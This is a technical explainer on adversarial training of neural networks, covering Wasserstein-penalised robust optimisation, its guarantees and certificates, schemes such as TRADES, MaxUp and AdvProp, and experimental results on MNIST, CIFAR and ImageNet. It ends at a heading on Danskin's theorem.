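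Lowering the penalty weight $\gamma$ toward 1 moves the peak of the penalised loss farther away, to $\gamma/(\gamma - 1)$. At $\gamma = 1.1$ the peak is at 11. At $\gamma = 1$ there is no peak, because the penalised loss is $z - 1/2$, which rises without limit. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the same ascent moves to 1.25, 1.53 and 1.85, and its steps keep growing. In an image, the legal brightness range would stop this growth, but only at the edge of another box constraint, and possibly at the wrong corner.

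Strong concavity also keeps the worst point from jumping during training. In the two-input example of the previous section, the worst point switched corners as soon as a weight changed sign. Sinha and colleagues prove that under the penalty, with $\gamma > L$, a small change in the weights moves the worst point only slightly, in proportion to $1/(\gamma - L)$. The outer step therefore works on a smooth function of the weights.

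### From single points to whole distributions

Sinha and colleagues arrived at the penalty from a broader problem. Like Wald, they wanted a low loss under every probability distribution that could plausibly be the true one, and they counted a distribution as plausible if it was close to the training data. This approach, called distributionally robust optimisation, requires a measure of how close two distributions are.

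They used the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a heap of earth, and $c(z, z')$ is the cost of moving one unit of earth from $z$ to $z'$, then the Wasserstein distance $W_c$ is the minimum total cost of reshaping one heap into the other. Many other measures, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, work well only when both distributions are spread over the same points, which around a finite training set means only reweighting the examples. A Wasserstein neighbourhood also contains distributions made of altered examples that were never in the training set. Setting the cost of changing a label to infinity keeps the labels fixed.

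Searching over all distributions within a distance $\rho$ of the training data $\hat P$ looks hopeless, because there are infinitely many. A duality theorem reduces it to searches over single points:

$$\max_{P:\; W_c(P, \hat P) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_P[\text{loss}] \;=\; \min_{\gamma \ge 0} \left[\gamma\rho + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi_\gamma(\theta, z_i)\right]$$

The left side cannot exceed the right. A plan that turns the training data into $P$ moves each training point $z_i$ to one or more destinations. At each destination, the loss minus $\gamma$ times the transport cost is at most $\phi_\gamma(\theta, z_i)$. Since the total transport cost is at most $\rho$, the expected loss under $P$ is at most the average of $\phi_\gamma(\theta, z_i)$ over the training points plus $\gamma\rho$. Blanchet and Murthy proved the harder half of the theorem, which shows that the two sides are equal for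 the best choice of $\gamma$.

With a fixed total budget, moving one training point farther leaves less for the rest. A fixed penalty $\gamma$ on movement removes this dependence, so the trainer can search from each point separately, one batch at a time. The drawback is that the trainer chooses $\gamma$ first and only afterwards learns how much robustness it gave, by averaging the transport costs of the moves. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, object that a fixed $\gamma$ may suit some budget but be far from optimal for the one the trainer has in mind.

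Ordinary adversarial training belongs to the same family. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* that it limits how far any single point can move, while the distributional version limits an average. An attacker limited only on average is stronger, because it can make small changes to images near a class boundary and larger changes to images farther away. In the 2025 experiments, a well-known robust CIFAR-10 network kept 57.05% accuracy when no colour value could change by more than 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, but 42.99% when the limit of 8 applied to the root mean square of the images' largest changes.

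### What the penalty does when moves are small

At a high price the search stays close to the original point, where the loss is nearly linear. Let $g$ be the input gradient there. The search then maximises $g^\top\delta - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2$, which is highest at $\delta = g/\gamma$, and the result is

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta, z_0) \approx \text{loss}(\theta, z_0) + \frac{\|g\|_2^2}{2\gamma}$$

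For large $\gamma$, penalised training is close to ERM with an added penalty on the squared norm of the input gradient. Each point moves a distance $\|g\|_2/\gamma$, so points where the loss is flat barely move, whereas a hard Euclidean limit of $\epsilon$ would move every point the full distance. Doubling the gradient norm doubles the distance a point moves and quadruples the amount it adds to the objective.

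In the one-number example, $g = 1$, so at $\gamma = 3$ the approximation gives $0.5 + 1/6 = 0.667$, while the exact value is 0.75. At $\gamma = 30$, it gives 0.5167, and the exact value is 0.5172.

The duality formula turns this into an estimate for a hard budget. If $G$ is the root mean square of the gradient norms over the training set, the right side of the formula becomes the average loss plus $\gamma\rho + G^2/(2\gamma)$. This is smallest at $\gamma = G/\sqrt{2\rho}$, where the added loss is $G\sqrt{2\rho}$. Since $\sqrt{2\rho}$ is the root-mean-square distance that the budget allows, a small budget raises the worst-case loss by that distance times the typical gradient norm.

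Bai and colleagues proved this expansion in 2023 for a wide range of norms. Their proof requires only that the loss changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved, a weaker condition than smoothness. If the limit applies to each image separately, the root mean square becomes a plain average, and with the max norm this is the estimate behind FGSM.

But the expansion guarantees nothing at a fixed budget. Chu (2026) points out in *Concave Certificates* that it is accurate only as the budget shrinks to zero and is not an upper bound on the worst case. In the one-number example, with a budget that allows a distance of 0.5, the expansion predicts a loss of 1.0, but the true worst case is 1.125.

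### What training is guaranteed to reach

Training alternates between the penalised search and the outer step. Let $F(\theta)$ be the expected value of $\phi_\gamma$ on data from the training distribution. Sinha and colleagues prove that with $\gamma > L$ and a suitable step size, $T$ weight updates satisfy

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla F(\theta^t)\|_2^2 \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{\frac{8 L_\phi \Delta}{T}} \;+\; \frac{2L_{\theta z}^2}{\gamma - L}\,s$$

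The left side is the average squared gradient of the training objective, which is zero where a small step no longer reduces the objective. In the first term on the right, $\Delta$ bounds how far $F$ starts above its lowest value, $\sigma$ bounds the noise from using one random example at a time, and $L_\phi$ is the smoothness constant of $F$ in the weights. This term shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, the standard rate for stochastic gradient descent on smooth non-convex problems.

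The second term comes from stopping the search early. Here $s$ is the gap between the penalised value the search reached and the true peak, and $L_{\theta z}$ measures how fast the weight gradient changes as the input moves. Taking more search steps shrinks this term quickly, but more weight updates don't reduce it. In the one-number example, the gap starts at 0.25 and falls to 0.0625, 0.0156 and 0.0039 over three steps. Both terms grow as $\gamma$ falls towards $L$.

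A small gradient doesn't mean the weights are the best possible, and the same is true in ordinary training of deep networks. The theorem also depends on concavity. Without it, nothing bounds $s$, and other arguments are needed.

### A certificate of robustness

The duality formula takes a minimum over all values of $\gamma$, so any single value gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss within distance $\rho$, namely $\gamma\rho$ plus the average of $\phi_\gamma$. Sinha and colleagues use this bound as a certificate. In the example with $\gamma = 3$, it equals $0.75 + 3\rho$. The search moved the point by 0.5, which corresponds to $\rho = 0.125$. At that $\rho$ the certificate is 1.125, exactly the true worst case. At $\rho = 0.5$ it is 2.25, while the true value is 2. The certificate is tightest at the $\rho$ the search reached and remains valid at other values.

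This use of the search needs the guarantee more than training does. On an ordinary network, the search gives only a lower bound on the maximum. When the function is strongly concave, a gradient close to zero proves that the search is close to the single maximum. Adding a small known correction to the value the search reached then gives an upper bound on the maximum.

A certificate for the whole population, not just the training examples, needs an extra term for sampling error. In one version of the theorem this term grows like $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of weights and $n$ the number of training examples. Deep networks often have more weights than examples, and Sinha and colleagues concede that the term may be too large for practical use where security matters. They leave it out of their plots. They also give a version that covers only a fixed set of test examples. This version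 has no such term, and it also bounds the average loss when each example has its own hard limit.

The certificate also applies to loss, while people usually care about errors. A low enough certificate still limits the error rate, but comparing two models by their certificates is riskier. Le and colleagues prove that a loss always ranks models in the same order as their robust accuracy only if it takes just two values for each label, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, and the gap between them is the same for every label. Cross-entropy doesn't meet this condition, and they found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 classifiers in which, under their attacks, the one with lower cross-entropy had the higher error rate.

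### How it did in experiments

The networks in the 2017 experiments are tiny by present standards, and the results matter mainly as a check on the theory. In the first experiment, Sinha and colleagues labelled points in a plane by whether they lay inside or outside a circle, with a gap between the classes. About 70% of the points were inside, so most of the danger came from inner points moving outwards, and a robust boundary should be a wide, round ring. Penalised training with $\gamma = 2$ produced such a boundary when the network used the smooth activation function ELU. The boundary was lopsided with ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and has a sharp corner at zero. ERM and single-step training also gave uneven boundaries.

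On MNIST they trained a small convolutional network with ELU activations and 15 search steps per example. At $\gamma \approx 0.37$, the penalised loss was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. Every training method they compared, including ERM, reached at least 99% clean accuracy. Under PGD attacks in both the Euclidean and max norms, every method that trained on worst-case points did better than ERM, and penalised training did best. Penalised training took 5 to 10 times as long as ERM, about the same as other adversarial training.

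Halving $\gamma$ made the concavity condition fail for more than 10% of the images and removed much of the method's advantage. In a separate comparison, penalised training with a small $\gamma$ did better than training against max-norm attacks on clean images and imperceptible attacks, but worse on large attacks, especially in the max norm. This fits the theory, because with a small $\gamma$ the method is a heuristic like the others.

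The third experiment was a control task, in which a program balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. During training, the penalised version replaced each next state with a nearby one in which the pole leaned further. Sinha and colleagues then changed the physics and counted how many steps the pole stayed up, out of a maximum of 400:

| Test conditions | Ordinary training | Penalised training |
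|---|---|---|
| As in training | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times stronger | 189.8 | 398.5 |

In three easier versions, both programs reached 400 every time. The gains in the harder versions are large, and the training procedure had no information about which physical quantities would change. But the result is weak evidence about deep networks, because the program stored what it learned in a table of 30 angles by 15 speeds. It was also compared only with a program that had no robust training.

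### Where the guarantee stops

The weight on the distance penalty must exceed $L$, which is large when the network's input gradient changes quickly. A large weight permits only small moves, so the guarantee covers only small to moderate robustness. $L$ is also hard to determine for a deep network. Sinha and colleagues suggest an approximate check that computes the curvature of the loss at each training example. This can reveal a failure, but it can't rule out stronger curvature a short distance away.

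The theory doesn't cover ReLU networks, because the gradient jumps at the corner of a ReLU, so no finite $L$ exists and no penalty is large enough to guarantee success. Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth activations for anyone who wants guarantees, and support this with a hardness result adapted from Katz and colleagues. Given a ReLU network and a box of allowed changes, finding the input with the highest loss is NP-hard. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula, and translates the formula into questions of the form "does any input in this box reach a loss of at least $b$?" A program that could always find the worst input quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and nobody knows an algorithm that does so for every formula.

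The result shows that some ReLU networks are hard to search, but not whether trained networks are among them. A smooth activation does not make the search easy by itself, because the penalised loss can still have many peaks when the penalty weight is below $L$.

The guarantee also depends on the choice of cost. It fails for the max norm, which most work on adversarial training uses. If the first pixel of an image has moved by 0.5, the second can move anywhere between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ without changing the max norm. The penalty adds no downward curvature in that direction, so it can't cancel the upward curvature of the loss. Sinha and colleagues offer only a heuristic for this case. Volpi and colleagues later used a cost that measures movement in a network's feature space, aiming to handle unseen kinds of data.

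### Later work on the distributional account

*Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Ho-Nguyen and Wright, 2021) works directly with errors instead of a smooth loss. It minimises the highest probability of misclassification over a Wasserstein neighbourhood, whose radius limits the total probability moved, weighted by distance. The attacker's best strategy is to move the correctly classified points nearest the decision boundary first, because they need the least movement to become errors. Suppose a model classifies 100 equally weighted points correctly and the nearest is 0.5 from being misclassified. A radius of 0.002 lets the attacker move a probability of $0.002/0.5 = 0.004$ across the boundary, so the worst-case error is 0.4%.

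For a small enough budget, the best classifier makes as few errors as possible on the original data and, subject to that, keeps the nearest correctly classified point as far from the boundary as possible. For larger budgets, it maximises the average distance over some fraction of the points nearest the boundary. For linear classifiers, the problem becomes minimising a regularised loss that isn't convex. Gradient methods still seemed to find the global minimum in experiments, and there is a proof that, for one class of symmetric distributions, no other stationary point exists. The proof doesn't cover deep networks.

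Bai and colleagues did the opposite in 2025 and gave up the guarantee to keep control of the budget. Their search uses the first-order expansion, in which an image's step is proportional to its gradient norm relative to that of the whole training set. They estimate the training-set norm from a random 10% of the data at every update. They fine-tuned five robust CIFAR-10 networks this way for up to 20 epochs, and accuracy under distributional attack rose by 1.15 to 9.66 percentage points. Accuracy under the usual per-image attack rose by 2 to 3 points for the two networks originally trained only on CIFAR-10 and fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points for the three trained with extra data. Clean accuracy fell for all five. The test attack was the same kind of 20-step search used in training, so the gains may shrink under a stronger attack.

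Chu's certificates don't require the loss to be smooth or even differentiable. They use a curve that shows, for each distance $t$, the largest rise in loss that a move of at most $t$ can cause at any training point. An attacker whose average distance is limited can mix long moves with short ones, so the worst-case rise may lie above this curve, but never above the lowest concave curve that covers it. Computing the curve exactly is usually intractable for a deep network, so Chu bounds it layer by layer. This improves on older bounds for layers whose output levels off, such as sigmoid and normalisation layers. For linear layers, ReLU and cross-entropy, it gives the same bound as the older method of multiplying the layers' maximum rates of change, so it offers no improvement for a plain ReLU classifier.

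Chu also determines when the worst-case loss is infinite, and finds that for a given loss and cost it is either finite for every budget or infinite for every budget. Take the loss $z^2/2$ again, but let the cost be the plain distance. Moving a fraction $r/D$ of the data a distance $D$ uses a budget of $r$ and raises the average loss by about $rD/2$, which grows without limit as $D$ does, however small $r$ is. With the squared distance as the cost, the worst-case loss is finite for every budget. The search at $\gamma = 0.5$ therefore diverged because $\gamma$ was too small, not because the worst-case loss is infinite. The minimum in the duality formula is at a $\gamma$ above 1.

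*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives bounds on the loss when new data is attacked. The probability that these bounds fail falls exponentially as the training set grows. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) applies the same penalised search to models that change the data they later receive, as when loan applicants adapt to a scoring rule. Its analysis assumes that the loss is strongly convex in the weights, which is not true of deep networks.

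## How are the found points put back into training?

FGSM, PGD and the penalised search all return an altered input, and the outer step then needs a loss to lower. The min-max formula implies training on the altered inputs alone, but people who care about clean accuracy usually do something else. Four common schemes fit in one loop. Here x' is the altered input, p(x) is the list of class probabilities the model gives for x, and "gap" measures how far two such lists differ:

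```
for each batch of inputs x with labels y:
    choose x' and L by one of these rules:
        replace:  x' maximises loss(x', y)
                  L = loss(x', y)
        average:  x' maximises loss(x', y)
                  L = a*loss(x, y) + (1-a)*loss(x', y)
        TRADES:   x' maximises gap(p(x), p(x'))
                  L = loss(x, y) + beta*gap(p(x), p(x'))
        MaxUp:    x' is the worst of m random copies of x
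                  L = loss(x', y)
    hold x' fixed and move the weights downhill on L
```

The program discards x' after each batch because, as the two-input example showed, the worst point moves when the weights change. (Volpi and colleagues do add found points to the dataset permanently, but they want to prepare a model for unseen kinds of data.)

When x' is held fixed, the update doesn't account for how changing the weights would change x'. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM allows no alternative, because the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere. They also tried differentiable perturbations, such as small rotations of the input towards the gradient. These improved the network much less, perhaps because the altered inputs were too easy to classify.

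### Replacing and averaging

Mądry and colleagues replace every clean input with its altered version. Goodfellow and colleagues instead average the two losses, with a mixing weight $a$:

$$a\,\text{loss}(\theta, x, y) + (1-a)\,\text{loss}(\theta, x', y)$$

Both schemes assume that x' has the same label as x. Goodfellow and colleagues set $a = 0.5$ as a first guess and never tried another value. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) still uses this equal mixture. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) uses a variant that runs PGD only on selected examples in each batch and adds a clean loss over the whole batch.

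With the equal mixture, error on clean MNIST images fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, a difference of ten images out of 10,000 that could easily be chance. Goodfellow and colleagues then enlarged each layer from 240 units to 1,600. With ordinary training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had an error of 1.14%. With the mixture, its error on clean validation images leveled off while its error on altered ones was still changing, so they used the altered images to decide when to stop training. Five runs gave errors of 0.77% four times and 0.83% once, an average of 0.782%. The fall from 1.14% is better evidence that the altered points reduced overfitting, although the stopping rule also changed.

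The network still misclassified 17.9% of FGSM examples, down from 89.4%, and its average confidence in those wrong answers was 81.4%. FGSM examples made with the gradient of the original, undefended network gave a slightly higher error, 19.6%. An attack that uses a network's own gradient should cause more errors than one that uses another network's gradient, so this result suggests that FGSM had become poor at finding worst-case examples for the network trained on its output.

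### Mixed batches and leaked labels

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, took the method to ImageNet with a network called Inception v3. In each batch of $m = 32$ images they replaced $k = 16$ with altered versions, and gave each altered image a weight of $\lambda = 0.3$:

$$\frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\left(\sum_{\text{clean}} \text{loss}(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \lambda \sum_{\text{altered}} \text{loss}(\theta, x'_i, y_i)\right)$$

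Half the images were altered, but they received only $4.8/20.8$, or 23%, of the total weight in the loss. The perturbation size varied randomly between images, up to 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, because networks trained at one size became robust only to that size.

The search took a single signed step towards the class that the model considered least likely. Training on the resulting examples raised accuracy under the same attack at size 16 from 29.5% to 73.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.6%. The robustness did not extend to a stronger, multi-step version of the attack, under which the network kept 1.5% accuracy, compared with 0.7% for ordinary training.

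Adversarial training had raised clean accuracy on MNIST but lowered it on ImageNet. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that altered points act as a regulariser, which limits how closely a model fits its training data. This helps when the model is overfitting. ImageNet models of the time still made many errors on their training data, so further regularisation could do more harm than good.

When Kurakin and colleagues trained with FGSM instead, the network correctly classified 88.7% of images that FGSM had altered by 8, but only 76.6% of clean images. They call this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its step, and a single step is so predictable that the network can learn to identify the label from the pattern. They count a label as leaked if the network classifies an image correctly when the attack used the true label, but wrongly when it did not. By this test, the MNIST network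 of Goodfellow and colleagues had leaked 79 of 10,000 labels at $\epsilon = 0.3$.

The effect disappeared when the search aimed at the least likely class, and also when it took several steps, presumably because the result was harder to predict. Avoiding the true label also improved accuracy on clean images, which in a shorter comparison was 74.9% after training with FGSM and 76.4% after training with steps towards a random class. So copying the label from x to x' can cause problems even when the label is correct, if the search has encoded that label in the image.

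### Penalising a change of prediction

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors a model makes under attack into two groups. Some inputs are wrong before anyone touches them. The others are right, but lie so close to the boundary between classes that an allowed change can push them across. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each group:

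$$\text{loss}(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \text{KL}\left(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\right)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum over classes of $p_k(x)\log\left(p_k(x)/p_k(x+\delta)\right)$. It is zero when the two predictions agree. The weight $\beta$ sets how much agreement counts relative to accuracy. Zhang and colleagues write it as $1/\lambda$. For two classes, they prove an upper bound of this form on the error under attack. The version with KL and many classes is a heuristic extension.

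The two terms conflict, for example, when points lie on a line and their true class alternates in intervals of width $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows the intervals makes no errors on clean points, but every point is within $\epsilon$ of a boundary, so an attacker can make it wrong everywhere. A classifier that gives the same answer for every point is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. A small $\beta$ favours the first classifier, and a large $\beta$ favours the second.

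TRADES adds a little random noise to x before the first step of its search. At x itself, the gap between the model's predictions on the original and perturbed inputs is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is also zero and a signed step wouldn't move the point.

The gap term doesn't use the true label, and this changes which point the search finds. Take the two-input model again, with weights $(2, -1)$, the point $(1, 1)$ and $\epsilon = 0.25$. The model gives label $+1$ a probability of 0.731. The largest gap in the box is 0.061, at $(0.75, 1.25)$, where the probability is 0.562. This is also the point that FGSM found. The schemes give these losses there:

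| Scheme | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.313 |
| Replace | 0.576 |
| Average, $a = 0.5$ | 0.445 |
| TRADES, $\beta = 1$ | 0.374 |
| TRADES, $\beta = 6$ | 0.679 |

Now suppose the true label is $-1$, so the model is wrong. FGSM moves to the opposite corner and raises the loss from 1.31 to 1.91. TRADES still picks $(0.75, 1.25)$, where the loss on the true label is only 0.83. TRADES treats x and x' as members of the same class, whichever class that is, and relies on the clean loss to correct wrong answers. The gap needs no label, so a trainer can also compute it on unlabelled data.

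Raising $\beta$ increases robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 to 5 on a mid-sized CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 44.7% to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.0% to 81.7%. A larger network trained with $\beta = 6$ had 56.6% robust accuracy against 20-step PGD, compared with 47.0% for the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained by replacement.

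Much of that ten-point lead seems to have come from tuning. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (Addepalli, Jain and Babu, 2022) describes later work in which the two methods performed equally well after careful tuning. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026), replacement did slightly better than one setting of TRADES, with 84.1% clean and 43.1% robust accuracy against 81.9% and 41.5%. TRADES remains a standard baseline, and *SORA* (2026) runs it with $\beta = 6$.

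### Keeping the worst of several random copies

MaxUp needs no gradient with respect to the input. Gong, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *MaxUp*, make $m$ random copies of each training image, compute the loss on all of them, and update the weights on the copy with the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{j \le m} \text{loss}(\theta, x'_{ij}, y_i)\right]$$

Ordinary augmentation averages the loss over an example's $m$ copies, so the first-order effects of zero-mean noise cancel, but they remain when training uses the maximum loss. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, Gong and colleagues show that taking the maximum adds about $c\,\|g\|_2$ to the loss, where $g$ is the input gradient and $c$ grows like $\sigma\sqrt{\log m}$.

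This search is very weak. With four copies, $c$ is about $1.03\sigma$, and a thousand copies would raise it only to about $3.2\sigma$. In a 784-pixel image, the noise has a typical length of $28\sigma$, and a step of that length along the gradient would raise the loss by about $28\sigma\|g\|_2$ under the same linear approximation. But Gong and colleagues wanted better clean accuracy, and argue that a mild search strikes a better balance for that purpose.

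Random copies also allow changes that gradient ascent can't easily make, such as crops or pasted patches. In the ImageNet experiments, each copy came from CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to their areas. With four copies per image, MaxUp raised the accuracy of CutMix slightly, from 78.6% to 78.9% on the ResNet-50 network and from 79.83% to 80.26% on the deeper ResNet-101. Gong and colleagues say the method adds no significant overhead, which somewhat understates the extra computation. A backward pass takes roughly twice the work of a forward pass, so three extra forward passes about double the total.

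### Why clean and altered inputs may need separate layers

Most image networks of the 2010s used batch normalisation. In each channel of a layer, it subtracts the mean over the current batch, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. During training it also keeps running averages of the batch statistics for use at test time.

When a batch mixes clean and altered images, its mean and standard deviation fit neither group. If a channel averages 0 on clean images and 2 on altered ones, each with a standard deviation of 1, an equal mixture has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41. Normalisation then centres clean images on −0.71 and altered ones on +0.71, and every later layer has to handle both distributions.

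Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, thought that this mismatch explained why altered points lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet. Kurakin and colleagues had recommended putting both kinds of image in the same batch. AdvProp, the method that Xie and colleagues proposed, keeps them apart:

```
for each clean batch x with labels y:
    x' = PGD on x, using the auxiliary normalisation layers
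    L  = loss(x, y)  through the main normalisation layers
       + loss(x', y) through the auxiliary normalisation layers
    move all weights downhill on L
at test time, drop the auxiliary layers
```

All other weights are shared, and the extra layers add about 0.5% to the parameters of a large network. Xie and colleagues compared AdvProp with the same mixture of losses and only one set of normalisation layers. With five search steps and $\epsilon = 4$, clean accuracy on ImageNet was:

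| Network | Ordinary training | Mixture, shared layers | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

On the ResNets, training on the mixture lowered accuracy with shared layers and raised it with separate ones. On EfficientNet-B7, the largest of a newer family of networks, the mixture already helped with shared layers, and separate layers added only 0.1 points. Xie and colleagues suggest that this is because larger networks represent clean and altered images more similarly. To check this, they ran clean test images through the auxiliary layers, which lowered accuracy by 3.4 points on the smallest EfficientNet but only 1.9 on B7. Size can't fully explain the difference, though, because the deepest ResNet still lost accuracy with shared layers.

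AdvProp helped more on harder test sets. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that networks often misclassify, B7 rose from 37.7% to 44.7%, and separate layers accounted for 4.3 of those seven points. The best search strength depended on the network. The smallest EfficientNet scored 77.6% with one step at $\epsilon = 1$ and 77.1% with five at $\epsilon = 4$, while B7 did better with the stronger search. These accuracies were records in 2019 but have since been surpassed. Part of the gain also came from extra computation. When *Fast AdvProp* (2022) cut AdvProp to 15 epochs to match the compute budget of ordinary training, its accuracy fell severely.

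Addepalli and colleagues also used separate normalisation layers in adversarial training, one set for lightly augmented images and another for heavily augmented ones. Strong random augmentation, such as changes in colour and contrast, usually helps ordinary training, but in adversarial training it lowered a CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy from 50.0% to 48.1%. They attribute the drop to the distance between augmented images and test images.

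### Later tests, including on transformers

Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, found that a ResNet-50 with shared statistics but separate scales and offsets matched AdvProp on both clean and robust accuracy, so the separate statistics were unnecessary. The arithmetic above makes this plausible, because a separate offset can move −0.71 and +0.71 back to the same place. They also tried layer normalisation, which handles each image on its own and so has no batch statistics to distort, but a network with shared scales and offsets still failed to keep its robustness.

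They then turned to the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them together with an extra learned vector, the class token. Two class tokens, one for clean images and one for altered ones, did the job of AdvProp's extra layers with 768 additional parameters out of 86 million. Accuracy on ImageNet, against a 40-step attack where robust, was as follows:

| Training | Clean | Robust |
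|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.64% | 0% |
| Altered images only | 76.88% | 56.19% |
| Equal mixture, everything shared | 82.37% | 0% |
| Equal mixture, two class tokens | 83.56% | 49.87% |

In the last row, clean accuracy was measured with the clean token and robust accuracy with the other token. The same network has almost no robustness with the clean token, so whoever runs it has to know which kind of input to expect. The most surprising result is in the third row, where the network had no robustness even though half the loss came from altered images. So a mixed loss doesn't guarantee even partial protection, and only a strong test attack will reveal the failure.

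Other papers also report gains in clean accuracy for transformers. *RobustART* (2021) trained networks on half clean and half altered images, which raised clean accuracy for transformers but lowered it for convolutional networks. In *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023), keeping the loss on clean images was crucial to the improvement.

### What the mixing ratio does to clean accuracy

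Kurakin and colleagues varied the number of altered images in each batch of 32. Clean accuracy was 78.2% with none, 78.3% with four, 77.6% with 16 and 76.3% with all 32. Accuracy under a single-step attack of size 16 rose from 29.7% with no altered images to 65.8% with four and 75.4% with 16, and using more than 16 added almost nothing. With separate class tokens, giving altered images more weight can instead raise clean accuracy. Rebuffi and colleagues found that lowering the clean weight $a$ from 1 to 0.4 raised clean accuracy to 83.76% and robust accuracy to 52.19%.

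Training on more altered data doesn't always make a model more robust. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026) compared five ratios of clean to altered passages on a language model with 14 million parameters. The passages were altered by adding misleading sentences, not by gradient ascent. Scores on altered passages peaked at 66.57% when they made up 20% of the training data, and scores on clean passages fell as that share grew. The study suggests that the model was too small to learn the patterns in both kinds of passage.

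Hou and Liu ran a controlled comparison on images in 2026. Their network receives the attack size as an extra input, which adjusts the scale and offset of its features, much as separate layers do in AdvProp. In training, each input stays clean with a set probability. Otherwise the attack size is 1, 2, 4 or 8, with equal chances. They changed only the clean share, and measured robust accuracy at size 8. For a ResNet-18:

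| Clean share | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92.08% | 43.45% | 64.49% | 17.95% |
| 33% | 92.77% | 44.85% | 66.22% | 17.57% |
| 43% | 93.85% | 45.16% | 67.97% | 18.18% |
| 50% | 93.62% | 44.23% | 68.68% | 17.99% |

More clean data raised clean accuracy by about 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100, without consistently lowering robust accuracy. On a larger network, however, going from 20% to 50% clean inputs on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy from 94.19% to 94.91% but lowered robust accuracy from 48.27% to 43.71%.

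The method's robust accuracies call for some caution because 20-step PGD overstates this network's robustness. At size 8, the network scores 45.16% under PGD, compared with 43.10% for a ResNet-18 trained only on altered images. Under AutoAttack, it scores 25.28%, compared with 31.29% for the ResNet-18. The clean accuracies also assume that the user specifies that the input is clean. When the user instead specifies an attack of size 8, the network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops from 93.85% to 87.44%.

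The size of the perturbations mattered more than the ratio. When Hou and Liu trained ordinary networks only on altered images, clean accuracy was 93.09% at size 1, 88.51% at size 4 and 84.07% at size 8, compared with 95.09% for ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (2026) also found a substantial loss of clean accuracy when comparing published robust models with ordinary ones of the same or similar architecture, though whether such a loss is unavoidable is a separate question.

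## Does training on the found points lower the worst-case loss?

All the schemes in the last section keep the found point fixed while updating the weights. After the update, a different point in the perturbation set may be the worst, and its loss may be higher than the old worst-case loss. Lowering the loss at the found point therefore does not necessarily lower the worst-case loss. The usual argument that it does relies on a theorem from the 1960s, and until 2023 most of the field thought the theorem proved more than it does.

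### Danskin's theorem

Take a single training example and write $g(\theta, \delta)$ for its loss at weights $\theta$ after a change $\delta$. Its worst-case loss is $\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in \Delta} g(\theta, \delta)$. Danskin's theorem gives the slope of $\phi$ under two conditions. The perturbation set must be closed and bounded, and the loss must have a weight gradient that varies continuously with both $\theta$ and $\delta$. If $\Delta^*(\theta)$ is the set of all changes that reach the maximum, then moving the weights in a direction $h$ changes $\phi$ at the rate

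$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta \in \Delta^*(\theta)} \; h^\top \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta)$$

When only one change $\delta^*$ reaches the maximum, $\phi$ has an ordinary gradient, $\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta^*)$, so the training program can treat the worst point as an ordinary training example. Moving the weights also shifts the worst point, but the loss is flat in every direction that point is free to move in, so a small shift hardly changes the loss.

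In the two-input logistic regression example, the worst corner was unique because neither weight was zero. If the second weight had been zero, the second input would not have affected the loss, and all the points along one edge of the box would have tied for worst. The penalised search also has a single maximiser when $\gamma > L$, so its outer gradient is exact if the search reaches that maximiser.

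### A corollary that fails at ties

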